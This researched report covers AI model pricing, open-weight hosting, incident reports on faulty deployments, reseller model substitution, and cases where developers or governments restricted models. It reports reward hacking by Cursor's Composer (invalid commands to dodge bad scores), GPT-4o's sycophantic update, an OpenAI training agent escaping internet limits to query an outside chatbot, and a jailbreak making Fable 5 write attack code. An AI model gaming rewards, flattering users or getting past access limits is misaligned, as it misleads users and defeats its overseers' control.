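Zhu's figures for tasks are inconclusive. One version of the index rises by 0.31 log points a year and another falls by 0.48, and both intervals include zero. Zhu had token counts only from July or August 2026 and had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. In the November revision, Zhu withdrew the first version's result for tasks.

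Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. As Zhu explains, this estimate covers the period since 2023 and tracks the cheapest way to reach a given performance, whatever the model, reasoning setting or number of tokens. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, so they can't test its estimate. There is fairly good evidence that a task gets cheaper once some model can do it. To get the full benefit, though, a customer has to keep switching to the cheapest model.

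### Several hosts for the same weights

When several companies host the same open-weight model, a customer can change hosts but keep the model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the wider market in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. They found that open models drove rapid growth in the number of models and hosts, and cost 90 per cent less than closed models of the same capability.

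Competition between hosts tends to keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of serving it. The host usually has no training costs to recover. If it charges much more than it pays for hardware and staff, another host can sell the same model for less, and if it charges less than its costs, it loses money. A model's sole supplier can charge whatever customers will pay, whether to recover the cost of training or because demand is high. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat open-weight prices as a better measure of technical progress than the prices of closed models.

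A rough check supports this. According to Epoch AI, the median host charged $0.10 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B when Meta released it in July 2024. In Patil's benchmark, running the same model on a busy H100 cost $0.31 per million output tokens at Microsoft's list price for renting the chip, or about $0.10 per million tokens when prompts are counted too. At Patil's estimates of discounted rents, the latter figure falls to between $0.03 and $0.07. The median host's price was close to these costs, though the benchmark is two years newer and probably used better software.

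The 90 per cent discount doesn't show how much profit closed developers make. In early 2026 Anthropic's gross margin was 85 per cent, so a host with the same serving costs could have charged 85 per cent less and broken even. A year earlier the margin was 12 per cent, and the host could have charged only 12 per cent less. An open model priced 90 per cent below Anthropic's models in early 2025 must therefore have been much cheaper to run.

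Changes in price over time distinguish the effects of profit margins from those of technology a little better. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slightly more slowly for open-weight models than for closed ones. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they still found a threefold yearly fall, which they attribute to more efficient models and software. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* also found smaller and more even price falls for open models. It suggests that cheap open models may have forced developers to charge less for new closed models around May 2024.

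### Who switches

Some customers have moved entirely to open models. The founder of Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, said the company had switched all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and saved millions of dollars, TechSpot reports. Other companies send only their routine work to cheap models, which can cut costs by up to 95 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal report.

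Demirer and colleagues found frequent changes among the leading models and developers, but most firms still concentrated their use on a single model. More firms were using several models than before, though this looked more like experimentation than a lasting division of work between suppliers.

Falling prices don't necessarily reduce what customers spend. Demirer and colleagues estimate that in the short run, a 10 per cent price cut increases use by slightly more than 10 per cent, which leaves total spending almost unchanged. In a later article, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold in total. According to a passage from that article quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms also used lower prices to buy more capable models. The median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30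 to 0.44 during 2025.

Zhu's data also suggest that customers look for better value. For 56 models with OpenRouter usage figures for 2025, the adjusted price fell by 86 per cent a year when every model counted equally, and by 95 per cent when popular models counted for more.

Open models' share of tokens can exaggerate their commercial importance. If open and closed models each handled half of all tokens, and the open ones were 90 per cent cheaper per token, they would account for only 9 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they are probably less loyal than people who use ChatGPT directly.

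### What list prices leave out

Many customers pay less than the published price. Developers give discounts for cached input, delayed processing and long-term commitments, and keep most of their agreements with large companies confidential. Zhu found three different prices for one model at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, a higher price recorded by an aggregator, and resellers' prices. If discounts grew over the period, actual prices fell faster than the index shows.

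Subscriptions can be far cheaper for heavy users than paying API list prices. SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on several plans until it reached their weekly limits. TechSpot reports that a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan provides up to $14,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while Anthropic's $200 plan provides about $8,000 worth. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI loses money on a subscriber who uses more than 5.7 per cent of the allowance, and that Anthropic does at about 10 per cent.

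Both percentages correspond to about $800 of use a month. The break-even formula for subscriptions then implies a gross margin of 75 per cent on tokens sold at API prices. Anthropic's break-even point would rise to $1,333, or 17 per cent of its allowance, at its reported margin of 85 per cent. OpenAI's would fall to $351, or 2.5 per cent of its allowance, at its 2025 margin of 43 per cent. The estimates therefore depend heavily on a margin that outsiders can't observe for any single product.

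Hosts can also sell different versions of the same model, and a customer who compares only prices wouldn't notice the difference. One host might store the weights with fewer bits, and another might accept only shorter texts.

The measures of quality are also uncertain. Zhu found that six of nine benchmarks worked differently for models from different years, possibly because developers had trained newer models on the test questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the measured gaps in quality between them. By one method, this reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices from 53 to 30 per cent.

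### How far behind open models are

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, but the change is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

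The lag varies between tasks. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The estimated lag also depends on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model that scored at least as high. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open developers will need to reach that score.

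Even if open models lag by only a few months, the lag affects prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices keep falling for low and mid-range models, while those of the most capable models hold steady or fall more slowly. A single OpenAI announcement widened the ratio between the company's highest and lowest prices from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. This pattern is consistent with open models putting pressure only on the prices of models they can match. Customers who need the best model still have to buy it from one of a few developers.

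### Who can use free weights

A large open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 fits on one server with eight H200 chips. Its weights leave 457 gigabytes of the server's memory free, enough for the KV caches of about 1,300 conversations of 5,000 tokens, or 65 of 100,000 tokens.

At the rent assumed earlier, this server costs $576 a day. DeepSeek charged about $0.48 per million tokens for the model, according to Epoch AI, so $576 would buy about 1.2 billion tokens. The organisation with 10,000 questions a day would need only about 8 million, which would cost less than $4.

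A successful host can easily exceed 1.2 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's own service processed nearly three times as many per server on the day it described, although many of those tokens were cached input. Far fewer companies can serve the model cheaply than can download it, because idle hardware is expensive. Still, a few competing hosts are enough to protect customers. If one host raises its price or drops the model, customers can move to another, or pay more and run the model themselves.

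Developing the next leading model takes much more money. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some developers have far less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, China, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

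The market so far partly supports both predictions about power. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, and many companies host them. Yet customers who could have used those hosts paid Anthropic almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even Meta, which has released its own open-weight models, wanted more Gemini capacity than Google could supply.

The hosts also depend on the few developers that train large models and publish the weights. If those developers stopped releasing new weights, hosts could keep selling today's open models, because nobody can recall published weights. But hosts would have nothing to match closed models released later, and could no longer push down the prices of those models.

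## Incident reports: how fast a model in use can be changed

A model's weights are weeks or months old when a company releases it, and they don't change while it answers. To fix bad answers, the company has to change the text that goes into the model, the checks around it, or the weights. Companies seldom publish how long such changes take. The best dates come from incident reports, in which a company explains what went wrong with its service.

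### From a line of text to a new base model

The quickest change is to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. It is text, so a company can rewrite it without changing the model's weights. A company can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain prompts or answers. Neither change removes the tendency that caused the problem, so an unusual prompt may still bring it out.

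If an update caused the problem, the company can restore the previous weights, provided it kept them. Otherwise it can do further training, usually starting from a base model, which is the product of the long main training run. The slowest option is to train a new base model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives times for the first two kinds of change. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives a time for further training at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

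| Change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o | The day OpenAI recognised the problem |
| Earlier version | OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update | About 24 hours |
| Further training | Cursor's coding model, Composer | About 5 hours |
| New base model | DeepSeek-V3 | About 54 days for the main training |

Cursor's retraining took less time than OpenAI's reversal, so retraining is sometimes faster than reversing a change. The computation for further training can take very little time. DeepSeek-V3's final stage would have taken about two and a half hours on all the chips used for its main training. Choosing the training material and testing the result usually take much longer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

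### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it praised virtually any idea and supported delusions.

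OpenAI had trained this version with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

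A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *s* of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − *s*) − 0.4 × *s* = 0.2 − 0.6*s*

Training favours the honest answer until user ratings make up a third of the reward, and flattery after that, so a fairly small adjustment can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI hasn't published its real scores or shares.

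OpenAI's automated tests looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks did not test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

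The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the model's flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If people enjoy flattery, they will rate it highly in both training and the test.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It began restoring the old version on Monday. On Tuesday, Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

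Most users therefore had the flattering version for about four days, and OpenAI took roughly half of that time to recognise the problem. The reversal took a further 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable. Copying the old weights takes much less time than that, but each running copy of the model has to load them. If a company took too many copies out of service at once, it would have too few left to answer its users.

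OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back updates over behavioural problems, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

### The right weights on faulty servers

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed its weights. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

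On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for texts of up to a million tokens. A routine change to the router on 29 August made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same servers as the first, so some users had far more trouble than others. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

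In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) guesses that the long-text servers ran a differently trained version of the model. Anthropic doesn't say whether this is correct, so the routing fault is only weak evidence that identical weights can behave differently.

Two faults on the TPU servers are better evidence, because Anthropic traced both to software. On 25 August, it introduced a setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A few people who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

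The other TPU fault affected how the software chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks at random from the most probable ones. Because the model runs across many chips, they must all identify the same tokens as most probable. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the chips could identify different tokens, and the most probable one was sometimes dropped.

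Anthropic had found an early form of this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model setups, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

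Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic fixed the routing software on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began.

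Claude Code had a similar problem in 2026. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

Six days later, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later measured a 3 per cent drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Although editing a system prompt is the quickest kind of change, the fault lasted four days, about as long as OpenAI's flattering update.

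According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, every change to the system prompt must now pass a broad set of tests for each model. This should prevent some mistakes but will also slow urgent corrections.

### What companies leave out of their reports

Companies usually publish incident reports after many people have complained. The reports leave out faults that nobody notices and small ones that users put down to bad luck. Outsiders don't have a complete list of changes, so they can't calculate how often one goes wrong. The times in these reports are useful examples, but they may not be typical.

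The company also decides how much detail to give. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o "relatively thin" and praised the much fuller account that followed. Kellogg appreciated the detail in Anthropic's 2025 report but thought the company owed its customers at least that much.

OpenAI had little reason to invent its testers' doubts, since they make its decision to launch look worse. Anthropic's dates match those in its public log from the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). Its assurance that it never lowers quality because of high demand is harder to believe, because it serves the company's interest and customers can't check it.

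Anthropic admits that neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its tests reproduced the 2026 faults at first. Users' complaints were better evidence in that case, although individual complaints are often wrong.

### How other people's requests can change an answer

Even a server that works correctly can give different answers to the same question. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks among likely tokens at random. An operator can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token, but the answers may still differ.

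Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Serving software changes the order of addition in such sums depending on how many requests are in the batch. In a large batch, each of the chip's processing units can do a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some units idle, so the software splits each sum among several units and combines their results. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though nothing that other users write gets into it.

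The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At that point, 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens, and the answers diverged from there.

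With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But this software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model. The researchers hadn't put much work into its speed, so the difference could probably shrink.

The experiment used only one prompt, and the different answers were not necessarily worse. But the variation makes real faults harder to find, because an engineer who sees two different answers can't assume something is broken.

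### Retraining every few hours

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. This seems to contradict the idea that a model in use has old weights. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. A training program uses these rewards to adjust all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it shows no significant decline.

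Cursor updates its model quickly because reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the examples. If each update took weeks, most of the data would come from an outdated version of the model.

In a comparison among users of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error, but it measured them on real work instead of an artificial benchmark.

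Composer also learned to exploit the reward system. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed the rewards.

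OpenAI's flattering update also came partly from rewards based on user reactions, and the company took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the fault. A developer working at Cursor's fastest pace could release 14 more versions in that time. Each would probably differ only slightly from the last, which limits sudden damage but could make a gradual decline harder to notice.

Frequent retraining shortens only the last stage of development. Cursor built both Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and both depend on that model's much longer training. The weights also stay fixed between updates, so a correction that one programmer makes in the morning cannot affect other people's answers until that afternoon at the earliest.

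The delay can't be shorter than

time until the user reacts + training + testing + release

Composer's users usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with people checking the results only every few hours or less often. Feedback on each finished task may then be more informative, but it will arrive later.

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor describes a model that changes its weights during a conversation. Such a model would come closer to removing the gap, but it would be harder to serve. Copies that learned from different users would no longer be identical, so the operator would have to merge their changes or keep separate weights for different users. Separate weights would also make it harder to serve a whole batch of requests with one read of the weights from memory.

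### One change for everyone

When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, ChatGPT's users didn't have to install anything. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can correct it for hundreds of millions of people within a day or two. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish better weights, but every host and private user has to decide whether to switch.

The same system spreads mistakes just as quickly. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users reached all of them in two days. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in its first 24 days, or about five hours' worth of requests. Releasing a change to a small share of users can therefore limit the damage, provided someone looks for the right symptoms. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first but misread the result.

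Separate hosting also limited how many customers Anthropic's faults affected. Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, and misrouting on Amazon's service never exceeded 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. But the routing fix also took longer to reach every service. Anthropic finished installing it on its own service and Google's by 16 September, and on Amazon's two days later.

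Identical copies also make a second opinion less useful. If two radiologists each miss 5 per cent of tumours and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25 per cent. But if two hospitals check each other's scans with the same model, and it misses 5 per cent, the second check could miss nearly all of the same tumours. Random variation between the model's answers would help a little, but it can't make up for something the model never learned.

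The GPT-4o episode shows that one fault can reach a very large number of people. Its effect on their decisions is unclear, because OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations the fault affected or how many people followed the model's bad advice.

Scientists who use the same supplier can also share its faults. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found these services in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers matched the advertised model.

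On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent correctly through Google's API but only about 37 per cent through the three services. Several research groups using the same service could therefore have agreed on a wrong result about Gemini. Zhang and colleagues tested only three services and didn't repeat the 187 studies, so they can't tell how many of them contain errors.

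### Which model is answering?

A host that replaces a model with a cheaper one can keep the difference in cost. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests ways for customers to detect this when they can see only the answers.

Asking the model for its name doesn't work well. The answer may identify the model's family, but it rarely reveals the exact size or whether the host has rounded the weights to fewer bits. A host can also use the system prompt to give the model a false name.

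Earlier research found that programs that recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used such programs to tell original models from versions with rounded weights, the programs were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also often too close to tell the two versions apart. On one broad test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent with its original weights and 77.8 per cent with 8-bit ones.

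A customer could instead compare a large sample of answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. This worked for some models, but it failed when the host sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. Checking for exact matches doesn't help, because answers from commercial services never fully matched those from the researchers' own copy in 100 trials at zero temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's results help explain why even honest hosts fail this test.

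The probabilities behind each token reveal much more, but the customer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and many hosts don't provide the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, and Anthropic's gave none.

A newer method is more promising when the host replaces the whole model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model many times to choose a letter, number or colour. Different models pick different answers most often, so the pattern of choices helps identify the model. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the method detected most substitutions among 16 models.

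That doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues, whose hardest cases involved rounded weights or only occasional substitution. The new test can also raise a false alarm if the host has only changed the system prompt or other settings. A dishonest host might pass the test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the real model.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues examined 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). Answers differed noticeably from the official service's at seven of the ten cheap resellers and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had a different result, so a reseller that passes once may fail later.

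Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. At least one charged for them. Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the extra tokens were hidden instructions or false accounting, and they can't identify the model that answered. Their sample wasn't random, and it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic substitutes models in its own service.

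Cai and colleagues think the best remedy is chips with a protected area that can certify which weights and software they are running. In their test, using the protected area reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when the chip handled 64 requests at once. Customers would have to trust the chipmaker, and hosts would have to offer the certificates. A certificate would expose a substituted model but not a bug in the approved software. Anthropic's TPU servers, for example, could have produced Thai characters in English answers even with the correct weights throughout.

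## Case record: who has restricted, changed or withdrawn deployed models

Customers still get answers when a host substitutes a cheaper model. Developers, suppliers and governments can also cut off access to a model entirely. In June 2026, users of one leading model lost access within hours.

Several groups have some control over a model in use. Whoever holds the weights can copy, run or retrain the model. The operator of a service writes the system prompt, sets the filters and can pass some requests to another model. Chip owners decide whose models run on their machines. Developers and resellers choose their customers and set the terms. Governments can make laws that bind all these groups. The developer of a closed model usually controls the weights, the service and much of the access, but often runs the model on someone else's chips.

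Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* recommends that developers prevent harm by keeping a model's weights on machines they control and letting people use the model only remotely. The developer can then block dangerous uses and give some people more freedom than others. Anthropic took this approach on 9 June 2026, when it released one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, passes questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

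*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies help governments regulate AI developers, much as banks help enforce financial rules. Most developers rent their computing power, so a cloud company could record who uses very large amounts of it, check some of what developers tell regulators, and cut off a developer that breaks the law.

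### When a developer ends access

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025, it released GPT-5 and removed the older models without warning. Many users protested, and within about a day Sam Altman promised that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could mean several hundred thousand people.

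Those users could complain, switch to a newer model or, if they could program, go on using GPT-4o through the API for a while. They couldn't keep a copy, because OpenAI had never published the weights. Cost was probably one reason for the retirement, since a little-used model still takes up chips, as Alibaba found with its hundreds of unpopular models.

A business customer may have a contract that gives it more time. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company that makes the code editor Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the most the contract provided for, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The contract also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Until the cutoff, Cursor could keep the models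 it had but would get no new ones.

OpenAI said it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, used OpenAI's models to train its own. In this method, called distillation, a developer collects a large number of answers from another developer's model and uses them as training material. Selling a model's answers therefore passes on a little of what the model learned in training, even though its weights never leave the seller's machines. OpenAI and Musk had also been fighting in court, so it's hard to tell how much of the decision was about the terms of service.

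Cursor stood to lose little if OpenAI withdrew its models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they handled about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The same article cites a report that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own model, Composer.

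OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access on 12 November without a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. Its users will get the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and SpaceX accepts "stronger protections" on how it uses the models and their answers, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

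Neither company published the price or the details of these protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public, or might rent SpaceX's data centres. OpenAI got new terms without switching anything off, so its power to refuse access may have worked as a threat.

OpenAI has also restricted its own use of its models. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would then pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Most newspapers described this as a pause in training. A few days later OpenAI launched its dots agents for the public, so the pause didn't end all tool use by its models.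 The company could stop this work quickly because it ran the models itself and didn't need customers' consent.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic has less control over its supplies than over its customers, because it depends on cloud companies that also resell Claude and compete with it. Hindustan Times reports that sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud company bills these customers, so it knows what they pay. Anthropic warned investors that its partners could use their position to favour their own models.

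A partner that did so would also hurt itself, since Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has less freedom, though, because it can leave its computing contracts with them only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach.

By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceX's AI business can cancel their contract at 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Over a quarter, that is nearly as much as its compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to replace that capacity, although it normally buys 12 to 18 months ahead.

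If SpaceX cancelled the contract, Anthropic would still have Claude's weights, so users would not necessarily lose the model. But Anthropic would have to rent chips at high short-term prices, lower its usage limits or train less. SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year, which is a good reason not to cancel, but it also sells a competing model, Grok, and could use the chips for that. Neither company has announced any plan to end the contract.

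### The letter that shut down Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered it to stop serving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The R Street Institute reports that they were off by midnight.

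The cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other companies' models could find them too.

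The government didn't publish its evidence, and Anthropic's comparison comes from its own tests, so outsiders can't determine how dangerous the jailbreak was. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but it did ask OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

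Amazon's role is awkward because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it, resells its models and competes with it. Officials take a report from such a company seriously, which gives a supplier influence beyond what its contracts provide. There is no evidence that Amazon's researchers meant to harm a rival, and testing a partner's model for weaknesses is useful work.

### Is answering a question an export?

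The Commerce Department used a law written mainly for goods and technical information. Its export rules let it send an individual company a private "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence. According to the law website Just Security, the department had regularly sent such letters to firms selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

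The rules also cover "deemed exports", which means that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count. A ban only on such releases wouldn't have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights. But Rozenshtein points out that it could have excluded some of the staff best able to fix the jailbreak.

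Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that serving a model counts as releasing it, since a user sends a prompt and gets text back. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. The government could answer that foreign developers might copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By that standard, the possibility of distilling Fable 5 wouldn't be enough to make serving it a release.

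Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers might themselves contain controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. This would explain a ban on particular answers better than a ban on the whole model, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to block only those answers. Commerce's letter named the models and didn't mention any type of answer, an objection raised in the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but barred citizens of every country except the United States.

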